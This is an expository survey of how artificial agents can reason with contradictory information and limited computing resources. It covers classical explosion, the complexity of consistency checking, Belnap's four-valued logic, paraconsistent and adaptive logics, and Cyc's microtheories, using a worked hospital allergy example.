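# Reasoning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Resources in Artificial Agents

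## Why an agent cannot keep all its beliefs consistent

Logic, philosophy and artificial intelligence all study how agents, human or artificial, reason when their information contains contradictions and they have too little time, memory or computing power to draw every conclusion that information supports. Agents with these limits are called resource-bounded. In the simplest case, a program's belief is a sentence that the program stores and will use as a premise.

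Contradictory information is common. For example, a hospital's records draw on doctors, laboratories, relatives and older files, and nobody compares them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), databases often become inconsistent because of data-entry errors or because they combine several sources, and the techniques for removing contradictions do not guarantee a consistent result.

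Designers of artificial agents have responded to inconsistency in different ways. Some change the logic so that a contradiction affects only related conclusions. Others divide the agent's knowledge into compartments, repair it, limit how far the agent infers, or replace true and false with numbers that measure evidence. To judge how much these methods help, the reader needs to know how much harm a contradiction does under the ordinary rules of logic, and why the agent cannot simply remove it.

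### What a contradiction does in classical logic

Classical logic is the system that Boole, Frege and Russell developed and that universities teach. Its simplest part, propositional logic, starts from atoms, which are sentences with no logical parts, and builds longer sentences with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". A valuation gives each atom exactly one value, true or false, and these determine the values of the longer sentences. For example, "p or q" is true when at least one side is true, and "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false.

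A conclusion follows from some premises when every valuation that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. A set of sentences is consistent when no contradiction (a pair p and not-p) follows from it. In propositional logic, a set is consistent exactly when at least one valuation makes every sentence in it true.

Now take a set that contains both p and not-p, and let q be any sentence at all.

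1. p (premise)
2. not-p (premise)
3. p or q (from line 1, because an "or" needs only one true side)
4. q (from lines 2 and 3, because not-p leaves q as the only side that can be true)

The argument works for any q, so every sentence follows from p and not-p. Logicians call this explosion. It also follows directly from the definition of consequence, by which a sentence follows from premises if no valuation makes the premises true and the sentence false. No valuation makes p and not-p both true, so none makes them both true and q false.

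The four-line argument is usually named after the logician C. I. Lewis, though William of Soissons found it in the twelfth century. No one in antiquity seems to have accepted explosion, and it became standard only when logic became mathematical at the end of the nineteenth century. People still do not reason this way in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* repeats the philosopher Mark Colyvan's joke proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers: the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself, therefore the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians would not accept this proof for publication. Physics offers a more serious example. In Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, electrons orbited without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which required them to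 radiate. Physicists drew useful conclusions from the theory without inferring that everything was true of electrons.

People avoid explosion, the inference of any conclusion whatsoever from a contradiction, without being told to, but a theorem prover that applies the classical rules to a database will not avoid it unless someone builds in a restriction. One way to do that is to replace classical logic with a paraconsistent logic, in which explosion fails. The more conservative approach is to keep classical logic and keep the beliefs consistent.

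### What a consistency check costs

A truth table always shows whether a set of propositional beliefs is consistent. It has one line for each valuation of the atoms, and the beliefs are consistent exactly when they are all true on at least one line. But n atoms need 2ⁿ lines, so each new atom doubles the work.

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, restated a calculation from his book *Minimal Rationality* that shows how little a faster machine helps when checking consistency with a truth table. Suppose a machine checks one line of the table in the time light takes to cross a proton. If a proton is 10⁻¹³ centimetres wide, the machine checks about 3 × 10²³ lines a second. In 20 billion years, the figure Cherniak used for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. The table for 138 logically independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ lines, which is more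 than 3 × 10⁴¹, so the machine would not finish. The exact assumptions hardly matter. Using today's estimate of 13.8 billion years lowers the number of propositions the machine can handle by one, and making the machine a million times faster raises it by about twenty.

The calculation is weaker than it looks because it depends on the choice of method. It measures the work needed to test for consistency with truth tables, which are a clumsy way to do it. Suppose that the 138 propositions fall into fourteen groups of ten or fewer and that no belief connects one group with another. Then one small table for each group, none longer than 1,024 lines, is enough to test the whole set. The difficulty of checking a set of beliefs depends more on the connections between them than on their number.

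Probably no method can quickly check every set of beliefs for consistency. Computer scientists call a problem tractable when some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution that quickly. Propositional satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some valuation makes every sentence in a given set true, is in NP because a single valuation is easy to check. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that it is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for satisfiability would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

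There is firmer evidence about particular methods, such as resolution, which many automated theorem provers use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes Armin Haken's 1985 result that resolution proofs of a simple fact, that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes, grow exponentially with n. Other proof systems can prove the same fact in polynomial length. Whether any system has short proofs for *all* logical truths is an open question, but most specialists expect that none does.

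These results concern the worst case, and Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, warned philosophers against reading too much into such results. He pointed out that almost any interesting problem is intractable in its general form, but programs still solve large classes of interesting cases. He is right, so no theorem shows that a given agent must fail on its own beliefs. But an agent that accepts whatever its sources send cannot ensure that it receives only easy cases, so it has no guarantee of success.

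A designer can keep consistency testing tractable by restricting the language of the agent's beliefs, for example to Horn clauses. These are rules whose conditions are plain facts joined by "and" and whose conclusion is at most one plain fact. But this restriction excludes even a rule as simple as "if the patient is not allergic, give drug Y", because its condition is a negation.

Checking consistency is harder in more expressive languages. First-order logic adds "all", "some" and predicates that apply to individuals, so it can express "every patient on this ward has had a skin test". Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that first-order logic is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a set of sentences is consistent, even with unlimited time. A program that lists all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there is none, the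 program may search for ever, and no general method can determine when to stop the search.

A useful belief set is also very large. Cherniak roughly estimates that a human mind holds three million items, counting perceptual patterns and motor skills, and he cites researchers in medical AI who thought that internal medicine alone would take a million facts. To be sure that a new belief is consistent with the old ones, an agent would have to compare it with every subset of them. Comparing it with the old beliefs one at a time is not enough, because three sentences can conflict even when any two of them are consistent: every patient on the ward has had a skin test, Ms Lee is on the ward, Ms Lee has not had a skin test.

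People cope with the size of their memory by searching only part of it. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, drew on the psychology of memory to argue that long-term memory resembles a set of files arranged by subject, and that a person can open only a small part of it at a time. Searching one file is quick but misses whatever is in the others, so contradictions between files can last for years. Larger files would slow the search, and smaller ones would leave more contradictions undetected. Cherniak held that any memory of that size faces this trade-off, and that better engineering would not remove it.

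### Logical omniscience

Most formal theories of knowledge and belief ignore these computational demands. They assume logical omniscience, that is, that an agent believes everything that follows from what it believes. Artemov and Kuznets (2012), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, treat this assumption as a matter of computational complexity. Taken literally, the assumption implies that anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic already believes every theorem, including those mathematicians have yet to find. By Church's theorem, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a first-order sentence follows from others, so the ideal agent would have to do something no computer can. Cherniak remarked that he could find no earlier discussion of this point among philosophers who used the ideal.

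Real agents miss valuable consequences of their beliefs, even when the inference is short. For at least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds leave clear spots in bacterial cultures. They also knew that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there, but they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak's explanation is that they stored the first belief with laboratory nuisances and the second with the theory of bacterial growth, so nobody had both in mind at once.

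Limits on reasoning can protect an agent from the effects of a contradiction. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, so an agent that believed all the consequences of its contradictory beliefs would believe everything. An agent with limited resources may believe both p and not-p without ever combining them. But this protection depends on luck, since a single line of reasoning can use both.

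Cherniak proposed replacing the ideal with a minimal standard, under which an agent must draw some of the useful inferences from its beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies, but not all. This is a plausible account of when something counts as having beliefs, but it leaves the programmer with the hard part of deciding which inferences the agent should draw and which contradictions it should look for.

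### The preface paradox

The obstacle so far has been limited resources. An example in *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) suggests that even a rational agent with unlimited time might end up with inconsistent beliefs.

An author writes a book that makes the assertions s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. She has researched each one and believes it. Readers found mistakes in all her previous books, so she writes in the preface that this one surely contains an error too. She therefore also believes not-(s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ). Each of her n + 1 beliefs has good support, but they cannot all be true. More computing power would not help her, because she already sees the inconsistency.

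The inconsistency is also hard to remove. If she drops s₇ and keeps the rest, including the preface, her remaining beliefs are consistent, but together they imply that s₇ is false, which she has no reason to think. Dropping the preface would mean claiming that her book has no errors, against all her experience.

In 1965, Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admitted the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that she must change her beliefs if the set is to be rational. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, later accepted that inconsistent belief can be rational and looked for criteria for when one may reasonably keep an inconsistent set. Cherniak had added that the size of the set matters. It is nonsense to assert p and add "some sentence in this list of one is false", but the same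 admission about a few million beliefs is close to common sense.

### Credences and the probability axioms

Numbers take much of the sting out of the author's position. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Write Cr(A) for an agent's credence in A. The probability axioms are three conditions:

- Cr(A) is at least 0.
- Cr(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

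Credences that obey the axioms are coherent. (Writers on paraconsistent logic sometimes use "coherent" differently, for a set of sentences that does not imply everything.) The axioms imply that Cr(not-A) = 1 − Cr(A) and that a contradiction has credence 0. Philosophers have argued in several ways that a rational agent's credences must be coherent, including by appeal to betting losses and to accuracy.

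A further rule covers learning. The conditional credence in A given E is

Cr(A | E) = Cr(A and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is above 0.

Conditionalisation is the rule that an agent who learns only E should adopt Cr(A | E) as its new credence in A. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 20% of those who do not. Before the test, the credence that a patient has the disease and will test positive is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the credence that she is healthy but will test positive is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. After a positive result, the credence that she has the disease is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third.

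Suppose the book's author has a credence of 0.99 in each of 300 assertions, and the errors are independent. Her credence that all 300 are true is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so her credence in the preface is about 0.95. These credences are coherent. The inconsistency appears only when she turns each high credence into a flat belief and joins the beliefs with "and". An agent that has to store plain sentences makes that conversion all the time.

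But using credences does not reduce the computation needed. The second axiom requires credence 1 in every logical truth, no matter how hard it is to prove, so a coherent agent must still be logically omniscient. Checking coherence is also at least as hard as checking consistency, because giving credence 1 to every sentence in a finite set is coherent exactly when the set is consistent.

Updating beliefs also takes computation. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that an agent with n beliefs might have to track the probabilities of 2ⁿ combinations, and concluded that people cannot revise their beliefs by adjusting probabilities. Millgram replied that most beliefs bear on one another only through a few others. For example, his beliefs about the corner grocery affect his beliefs about East Asian politics only through his belief that the newspaper he buys there is genuine. A Bayesian network,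 a diagram showing which propositions depend directly on which others, takes advantage of this structure. If the connections form a tree, updating takes time proportional to the longest path through it. The reply succeeds against Harman's general claim, but it helps only an agent whose beliefs are this sparsely connected.

An agent cannot conditionalise on a contradiction such as "p and not-p", because its credence is 0 and the formula would divide by zero. The agent can instead conditionalise on the consistent statement "one source reported p and another reported not-p", but then it needs credences about how often each source is wrong.

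### Contradiction, ignorance, uncertainty and vagueness

Contradiction, ignorance and uncertainty can each leave an agent without a definite answer, and they are easy to confuse. If one chart records a patient's blood group as O and another records that it is not O, the agent has a contradiction, with evidence both for and against the statement "her group is O". Such a statement is called a glut. If no chart mentions her blood group, the agent is ignorant, and the statement is a gap, with no evidence either way. If the agent knows only that 45% of the people in her region have group O, it is uncertain. Its evidence is consistent and justifies a credence of 0.45 in the statement.

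Vagueness is a different problem. Suppose the patient is 172 centimetres tall and someone asks whether she is tall. The agent may know her height to the millimetre and still have no clear answer, because the word "tall" has no sharp boundary. More evidence would resolve the doubt about her blood group, but not the doubt about whether she is tall.

The same credence can reflect different states of evidence. A credence of 0.5 may come from two equally good reports that conflict, from no information at all, or from the known odds of a fair coin. A doctor would query the records in the first case, order a test in the second, and accept the odds in the third.

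### The hospital example

We can compare designs using one small case, in which an artificial agent in a hospital holds the following information about a patient.

- Three reports state that she is allergic to penicillin.
- One report states that she is not.
- If she is allergic, give drug X.
- If she is not allergic, give drug Y.
- The ward is on the third floor.

Someone asks the agent four questions: whether the patient is allergic, whether she gets X or Y, which floor the ward is on, and whether an arbitrary sentence unrelated to the records, such as "she has diabetes", follows.

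Suppose first that the agent accepts the content of every report and reasons classically. It then believes both that she is allergic (a) and that she is not (not-a). By the principle of explosion, every statement follows from these two beliefs.

| Question | Why the agent answers yes | Why it also answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Is she allergic? | Three reports state a | One report states not-a |
| Does she get X? | a, with the first rule | Explosion |
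| Does she get Y? | not-a, with the second rule | Explosion |
| Is the ward on the third floor? | The agent has this stored as a fact | Explosion |
| Does she have diabetes? | Explosion | Explosion |

An agent that believes both that a patient is allergic and that she is not can infer any claim. From the first belief, it can infer "she is allergic or she has diabetes". Since it also believes she is not allergic, it can then conclude that she has diabetes. It can use the same steps to conclude that the ward is on the fourth floor, so a contradiction about one allergy makes the agent useless on every subject.

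An experienced nurse with the same file would have no trouble with most of this. She would see that the ward is on the third floor, that nothing in the file is relevant to diabetes, and that the reports about the allergy conflict, with more for it than against it. She would want to settle the allergy question before anyone gave the patient Y.

Her remark about the number of reports relies on information that the classical agent has discarded. In classical logic, repeating a premise doesn't change what follows from it, so three reports against one, thirty against one and one against one all amount to the same inconsistent set. The agent could avoid the contradiction by storing "the first report states that she is allergic" instead of "she is allergic", and likewise for the others. Those four sentences are consistent, but the agent cannot conclude anything about the allergy from them without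 a rule for inferring what is true from what the reports state. If that rule trusts every report, the contradiction returns.

Deleting all four reports would also restore consistency, but the agent would lose all the information in them. The classical agent would still know that the patient gets X or Y, because she is either allergic or not, and there is a rule for each case.

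## Belnap's question-answering computer and its four truth values

In 1977 the American logician Nuel Belnap published two papers, "How a computer should think" and "A useful four-valued logic", about a machine much like the hospital agent. The machine receives data from several fallible sources and answers people's questions, partly by inference. Belnap did not want a small error in the data to produce irrelevant conclusions. He proposed that the machine record what its sources have told it about each simple statement, and reason from those records.

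In 1977, Belnap interpreted the four values of an existing formal system as states of information. Logicians call this system Belnap–Dunn logic or first-degree entailment (FDE). Martins, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics*, trace it to work by Alan Ross Anderson and Belnap in 1963 and to J. Michael Dunn's four-valued account of 1966.

### Calculating with the four values

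The computer keeps a pair of marks (x, y) for each atom. The first is 1 if some source has asserted the atom, and the second is 1 if some source has denied it. Each mark is otherwise 0.

| Value | Pair | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | The ward is on the third floor |
| False | (0, 1) | The ward is not on the third floor |
| Both (a glut) | (1, 1) | She is allergic |
| Neither (a gap) | (0, 0) | She has diabetes |

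The names of the truth values are a little misleading. Belnap glossed True as "told true", meaning only that a source has asserted the statement and none has denied it. The source need not be a person, and *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) proposes using a language model.

If A has the pair (x₁, y₁) and B has the pair (x₂, y₂), the compounds get these values:

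- not-A: (y₁, x₁)
- A and B: (min(x₁, x₂), max(y₁, y₂))
- A or B: (max(x₁, x₂), min(y₁, y₂))

Negation swaps the evidence for a sentence with the evidence against it. Evidence for "A and B" requires evidence for both parts, while evidence against either part is evidence against the whole. Evidence for either part of "A or B" is evidence for the whole, while evidence against the whole requires evidence against both parts. If every atom is True or False, these rules give the classical truth tables.

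The four values have two orderings. In the truth ordering, a sentence's value rises when the computer gains evidence for the sentence or loses evidence against it. False is at the bottom, True is at the top, and Both and Neither lie between them and are not ranked against each other. In the information ordering, a sentence's value rises when the computer gains evidence of either kind. Neither is at the bottom, Both is at the top, and True and False lie between them.

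New reports only move an atom up the information ordering. Under the three rules, adding a mark to an atom never removes a mark from a compound, so the computer can answer before all its data are in without having to erase a mark later. Belnap took the requirement that marks only accumulate from the computer scientist Dana Scott's work on approximation. Majkić (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption*, proposes the same scheme for a robot's memory, with every simple fact starting as unknown.

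A entails B when, under every assignment of the four values to the atoms, the value of A is at or below the value of B in the truth ordering. Equivalently, whenever there is evidence for A there is also evidence for B, and whenever there is evidence against B there is also evidence against A. Several premises entail B when their conjunction does.

Checking the first condition is enough, as Kato (2026) notes in *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* when describing the standard equivalent definition. This is because if we exchange Both and Neither throughout any assignment, the rules exchange them in every compound statement too. A statement that had evidence against it then lacks evidence for it, and vice versa, so an assignment that broke the second condition becomes one that breaks the first.

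### Why Both and Neither make False

Oddly, the rule for "and" gives False (0, 1) for the conjunction of Both (1, 1) and Neither (0, 0). In the hospital example, "she is allergic and she has diabetes" is therefore False, although the reports on the allergy conflict and nobody has mentioned diabetes. The rule for "or" makes "she is allergic or she has diabetes" True, with no sign of the conflict.

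The result makes sense under Belnap's reading. The report that she is not allergic is evidence against the conjunction, and there is no evidence for it because there is no evidence that she has diabetes. If a test later shows that she has diabetes, the conjunction rises from False to Both, and the computer does not have to retract anything.

Treating the value False as settled can lead to mistakes. Kato uses the four values to model strategic conflicts, where a possible state of affairs is a combination of the parties' options. If the evidence about one option conflicts and there is no evidence about another, the state that combines them gets the value False and counts as infeasible. Kato calls this rule pessimistic, which is true if the analyst hopes for that state. But if the state is an attack by an opponent, the rule is dangerously optimistic.

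Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, changes the tables instead. He replaces Neither with "not known yet" and adds a fifth value, "unknowable". A conjunction of Both and "not known yet" is not known yet, because it could still turn out to be Both or False. This removes the oddity, but the inference from p to "p or q" now fails. If p is Both and q is not known yet, "p or q" is also not known yet, and Basu does not count that value as acceptable. Yet the disjunction will be acceptable whatever value q eventually takes. An agent using these tables could affirm the allergy but not "allergy or diabetes", which is a serious drawback.

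### How explosion fails

To show that a contradiction does not entail everything, we need one assignment that gives evidence for p and for not-p but none for q. Let p be Both and q be False. Then not-p is also Both, so there is evidence for both premises but none for the conclusion.

The same assignment shows which step of Lewis's four-line argument fails. The step from p to "p or q" is valid in FDE. The next step, disjunctive syllogism, goes from "p or q" and not-p to q. It fails here because each premise has the value Both while q is False. Disjunctive syllogism relies on evidence against p removing p's support for "p or q". When p is Both, that support remains, and it may be the only support "p or q" has.

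More generally, Kato points out that in FDE, A can entail B only if they share at least one atom. So no contradiction in the hospital's records can lead to a conclusion such as "she has diabetes" if the records do not mention diabetes.

### The hospital example with four values

Classical logic treats "if p then q" as the material conditional, "not-p or q". Let a be "she is allergic", x "she gets X" and y "she gets Y". On this reading, the two prescribing rules become "not-a or x" and "a or y".

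Since a is Both, there is evidence for a and for not-a, and so for both rules, whatever the values of x and y. Everything in the file can therefore hold while x and y are Neither, which makes "she gets X or Y" Neither as well. The classical agent could infer that disjunction from the rules alone. The FDE agent can infer only that she gets X, or she gets Y, or the evidence about her allergy conflicts, and it already knows that the evidence conflicts.

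The material conditional therefore cannot serve as a prescribing rule. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) notes more generally that modus ponens, the inference from p and "if p then q" to q, fails on this reading when p is Both. *Making Belnap's "Useful 4-Valued Logic" Useful* goes further and denies that FDE is computationally useful without a proper conditional. The paper adds one and presents a working reasoning program.

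Belnap saw that rules needed separate treatment. He took a rule given as input to be an instruction to make the smallest addition of marks to the records that leaves the conclusion at least as high as the condition in the truth ordering. Evidence for the condition therefore adds evidence for the conclusion, and evidence against the conclusion adds evidence against the condition. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* describes a related view from the 1970s, on which "if A then B" means that a question-answering system can find out about B by checking A.

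If the computer treats the rules as instructions, it marks "she gets X" True because of the evidence that she is allergic, and it marks "she gets Y" True because of the evidence that she is not.

| Question | Rules as "not-p or q" | Rules as instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Is she allergic? | Both | Both |
| Does she get X? | Neither | True |
| Does she get Y? | Neither | True |
| Does she get X or Y? | Neither | True |
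| Is the ward on the third floor? | True | True |
| Does she have diabetes? | Neither | Neither |

The values for the floor and the diabetes are what the nurse would want under either reading, but the values for the drugs are not. Belnap's instructions recover "X or Y", but they also yield recommendations for both drugs, and the value True doesn't show that each recommendation depends on one side of a conflict. A program that acted on these values would need to trace them back to the reports before it gave anyone a drug.

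The nurse also noticed that there were three reports on one side and one on the other. A pair of marks cannot express this, because one report on each side would also give Both. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* treats the two marks as sets of sources, which preserves the count. Other systems assign probabilities to the four values.

### Reports that are not simple statements

The hospital's sources reported on single atoms. Suppose a porter instead reports that a blood sample is in the laboratory or the fridge, without knowing which. The atoms both remain unmarked, so the rule for "or" gives the disjunction the value Neither, even though the porter asserted it.

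Belnap called an assignment of the four values a set-up. To handle a report that the sample is in the laboratory or the fridge, he let the computer keep several set-ups at once. One has evidence that the sample is in the laboratory, another has evidence that it is in the fridge, and the computer affirms only what has evidence in both. Avron, Ben-Naim and Konikowska, in *Processing Information from a Set of Sources*, handle the same problem with truth tables in which the values of a compound sentence's parts do not always determine the value of the whole.

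The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* imagines a server that collects answers from several of Belnap's machines. One machine reports that a statement is True and another that it is Both. To keep every such combination distinct, the server needs sixteen values, one for each set of the original four. It could merge all the marks and use only four values, but then it could not distinguish one machine with conflicting data from two machines that disagree. That loss hardly matters for a question about one allergy, but it would matter more to someone trying to find the faulty machine.

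### What entailment costs

If the computer has a set-up in memory, it can find the value of any sentence in one pass through the sentence. Deciding whether one sentence entails another is harder, because entailment is defined over every possible assignment.

Deciding FDE entailment is coNP-complete in general, as is testing classical validity. Suppose we add "p or not-p" to a set of propositional sentences for each atom in it. In FDE, the enlarged set entails the disjunction of all the contradictions "p and not-p" exactly when the original set is classically inconsistent. This is because an assignment that refuted the entailment would have to make every atom either True or False, so it would be a classical valuation on which all the original sentences are true. A fast method for FDE entailment would therefore also be a fast method for checking classical consistency.

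Entailment is easy to check when the premises and the question are all clauses, meaning disjunctions of atoms and negated atoms. The premises then entail the question exactly when every part of some premise also occurs in the question. The hospital's file consists of the clauses "a", "not-a", "not-a or x", "a or y" and "the ward is on the third floor". Each has a part that does not occur in "x or y", so the file does not entail it. A program can establish this by comparing the clauses.

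The test works because p and not-p behave in FDE like two unrelated atoms. Classical provers that use resolution depend on a form of disjunctive syllogism, combining "p or q" with "not-p or r" to get "q or r". FDE is fast for clauses because it leaves out this inference.

### LP and the claim that some contradictions are true

The logic LP, which the philosopher Graham Priest introduced in 1979 as a "logic of paradox", has the values True, False and Both but not Neither. Florencio Asenjo had used the same truth tables earlier. An inference is valid in LP if the conclusion is True or Both whenever all the premises are.

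LP has no gaps, so "p or not-p" always holds in it, as does every other classical logical truth. FDE has no logical truths, because a sentence whose atoms are all Neither is itself Neither. But gluts make the same inferences fail in LP as in FDE. For example, if a is Both and x and y are False, the hospital's file holds but "she gets X or Y" does not.

Martins and colleagues describe an LP database as one that admits contradictions but assumes its information is complete. They contrast it with a database that follows Kleene's logic K3, which allows gaps but not contradictions, and define how each would read the other's data. A K3 database that consults an FDE database treats Both as False. If the ward's FDE database has Both for "she is allergic", the pharmacy's K3 database will get False for that statement and for "she is not allergic". A pharmacy program that checks only the first statement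 would let her have penicillin.

Priest also defends dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are actually true. His best-known example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it describes, so it is true. Either way, it is both true and not true. The argument uses little more than the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes. Priest thinks we should keep this principle and accept the contradiction.

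Most philosophers would rather give up something else than accept that the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", is both true and false. Alfred Tarski held that a consistent language cannot contain its own truth predicate, which rules the liar sentence out. Others hold that the sentence is neither true nor false. But then it is not true, which is how it describes itself, so the paradox returns. Critics of dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, also object that if not-p is compatible with p, asserting not-p does not rule out p, and it becomes hard to see how anyone could disagree with anyone. Priest replies that rejecting a claim is a different act from asserting its negation.

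The values in Belnap's computer record what sources have asserted. Sources can contradict each other about a world that contains no contradictions, so the computer does not depend on whether any contradictions are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing contradictory assertions with true contradictions, and notes that the values of the Logic of Paradox (LP) can also stand for an agent's commitments rather than for truth. Even a dialetheist doctor, who believes that some contradictions are true, would order a skin test if sources disagreed about a patient's allergy, since nobody thinks that the patient both is and is not allergic.

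The difference affects what an agent should do with a glut. A true contradiction needs no further investigation, while conflicting reports mean that at least one source is wrong. Basu's machine stops computing when it reaches Both, but the hospital agent has reason to keep investigating.

### Getting the lost inferences back

Giving up disjunctive syllogism is a serious loss. Suppose that after the porter's report, a technician reports that the sample is not in the laboratory. Anyone would now look in the fridge. But one of Belnap's set-ups already had evidence that the sample was in the laboratory. In that set-up, "in the laboratory" becomes Both and "in the fridge" stays Neither, so the computer cannot conclude that the sample is in the fridge, even though the two reports don't contradict each other.

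The inference fails only when "in the laboratory" is a glut, so the missing premise is that it isn't one. In Brazil, Newton da Costa and his successors developed logics in which an agent can state that premise. Carnielli and Testa survey these logics of formal inconsistency in *Paraconsistent Logics for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. The logics add an operator ∘, where ∘p means that p is consistent. An arbitrary q does not follow from p and not-p alone, but it does follow from p, not-p and ∘p.

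This limited form of explosion is enough to restore disjunctive syllogism. Suppose we have "p or q", not-p and ∘p. If p holds, then p, not-p and ∘p together give q. If q holds, we already have q. So q follows in either case. Carnielli and Testa cite a theorem that a conclusion follows classically from some premises exactly when it follows in mbC, one of the basic logics in the family, from those premises plus suitable consistency assumptions. The agent can therefore still draw any classical inference, but it has to state the consistency assumptions it is making.

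mbC also has a conditional that obeys modus ponens, and it keeps "p or not-p". Applied to the hospital's rules, it gives "X or Y" from the rules alone, by considering the two cases. But once the conflicting reports go in, it gives X and Y separately too, just as Belnap's instructions did. Adding ∘a makes matters worse, since a and not-a are both present and everything follows. The operator helps with the sample and does nothing for the allergy.

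Martins and colleagues read ∘p as meaning that someone with the authority to do so has certified the information about p as reliable. This adds two values, "certified true" and "certified false", to Belnap's four. If an allergist tests the patient and certifies that she is not allergic, classical reasoning about the allergy becomes safe again. However, the logic does not help decide whom to trust, and an agent with millions of statements cannot wait for a person to certify each one.

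Adaptive logics, which the Belgian logician Diderik Batens pioneered, avoid the certificates by assuming that each statement is consistent until a contradiction appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with the premises p, "not-p or r", "not-r or s", not-s, and "s or t". The reasoner first infers t from not-s and "s or t". It then infers r from p, and s from r. Now it has both s and not-s, so it withdraws t, which it had inferred by assuming that s was consistent.

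An adaptive reasoner immediately concludes that the sample is in the fridge. In the allergy case, it withdraws any conclusion about X or Y that depends on a being consistent, including "X or Y" on the material reading. This is close to how the nurse reasons, and it answers most of the complaint about lost inferences. But it reintroduces the problem of checking consistency. A conclusion is final only if no contradiction will ever undermine it, and in some adaptive logics no procedure is guaranteed to confirm every final conclusion. An agent with limited time therefore has to act on conclusions it may later withdraw, even when the action, such as giving a drug, cannot be undone.

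## Cyc's separate contexts and the repair of inconsistent databases

Belnap, Priest and da Costa stopped contradictions from spreading by giving up some classical inferences. A designer who wants to keep those inferences has to keep both sides of a contradiction from being premises in the same argument. The designer can store conflicting statements in separate compartments, delete enough statements to make the rest consistent, or work out what would follow under every way of making those deletions.

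### Cyc's microtheories

The best-known system with separate compartments is Cyc, a collection of common-sense knowledge that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Cyc's staff write its rules by hand in a formal language that extends first-order logic. To illustrate the problem Lenat wanted to solve, Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006) describe a program for diagnosing skin diseases in *Common Sense Reasoning*. When someone answers the program's questions about a rusty 1969 Chevrolet, it concludes that the car has measles, because it has no rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

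At first, all of Cyc's rules were in one collection. Lenat (1998) recalled in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* that the team split the collection into hundreds of contexts in 1989, when it had more than 100,000 rules. Each context, or microtheory, consists of assertions and the assumptions under which they hold. For example, "fluorine is a gas" belongs to a microtheory that assumes normal temperature and pressure.

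Panton and colleagues give the example of a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire and, a moment later, that vampires don't exist. The first statement is about fiction and the second is about the real world, so Cyc's staff would put them in different microtheories. They require each microtheory to be consistent, but not the whole collection, because they think nobody could keep millions of assertions consistent. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a brochure from Cyc's developer, Cycorp, compares this arrangement to treating the ground as flat in everyday life while knowing that the Earth is round.

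Consistency within a microtheory matters because theorem provers usually test a proposed answer by adding its negation to the axioms and looking for a contradiction (Lenat and Marcus, 2023, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*). If the axioms already contradict one another, this method can "prove" any answer.

But nobody can guarantee that every microtheory is consistent, since no algorithm can decide consistency in a language as expressive as Cyc's. Lenat also said that the team had switched off Cyc's general theorem prover about ten years earlier, after it timed out on more than a million consecutive queries. Over 1,100 specialised programs now do the reasoning, within time limits. One tool warns an editor when a new assertion appears to conflict with an old one, and the editor then works out the context in which each is true. Contradictions that none of these programs finds remain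 in the microtheory.

### How a query selects its contexts

Cyc's contexts, called microtheories, range from general to specific, and the specific ones inherit assertions from the general ones. The context for Canadian professional hockey, for example, inherits from those for hockey, Canadian sports and the real world. A query can use only the assertions visible from its context, which also speeds up the search because Cyc doesn't have to search the rest of its knowledge. Doug Foxvog, a former Cycorp ontologist, explains that users create a context for their project and choose the general contexts from which it inherits. In 2023, Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

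Because Cyc keeps its contexts separate, it may miss a conclusion whose premises are in different contexts. For example, if the porter's report about the blood sample is in one context and the technician's is in another, the agent can conclude that the sample is in the fridge only if it queries a context that inherits both. Cyc can make this inference, which Belnap's computer could not, but it may not have both premises available.

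Lenat's team ran into this problem when they would put P in one context and "P implies Q" in another. Cyc would fail to conclude Q because it could not import one of the two into the query's context. Importing assertions took so much computation that the team allowed it only in trivial cases.

In 1998, Lenat proposed locating each assertion on twelve dimensions, including time, place and culture. If P holds in Texas in the 1990s, and the rule that P implies Q holds in the United States from 1950 onwards, then Q holds where the two contexts overlap, in Texas in the 1990s.

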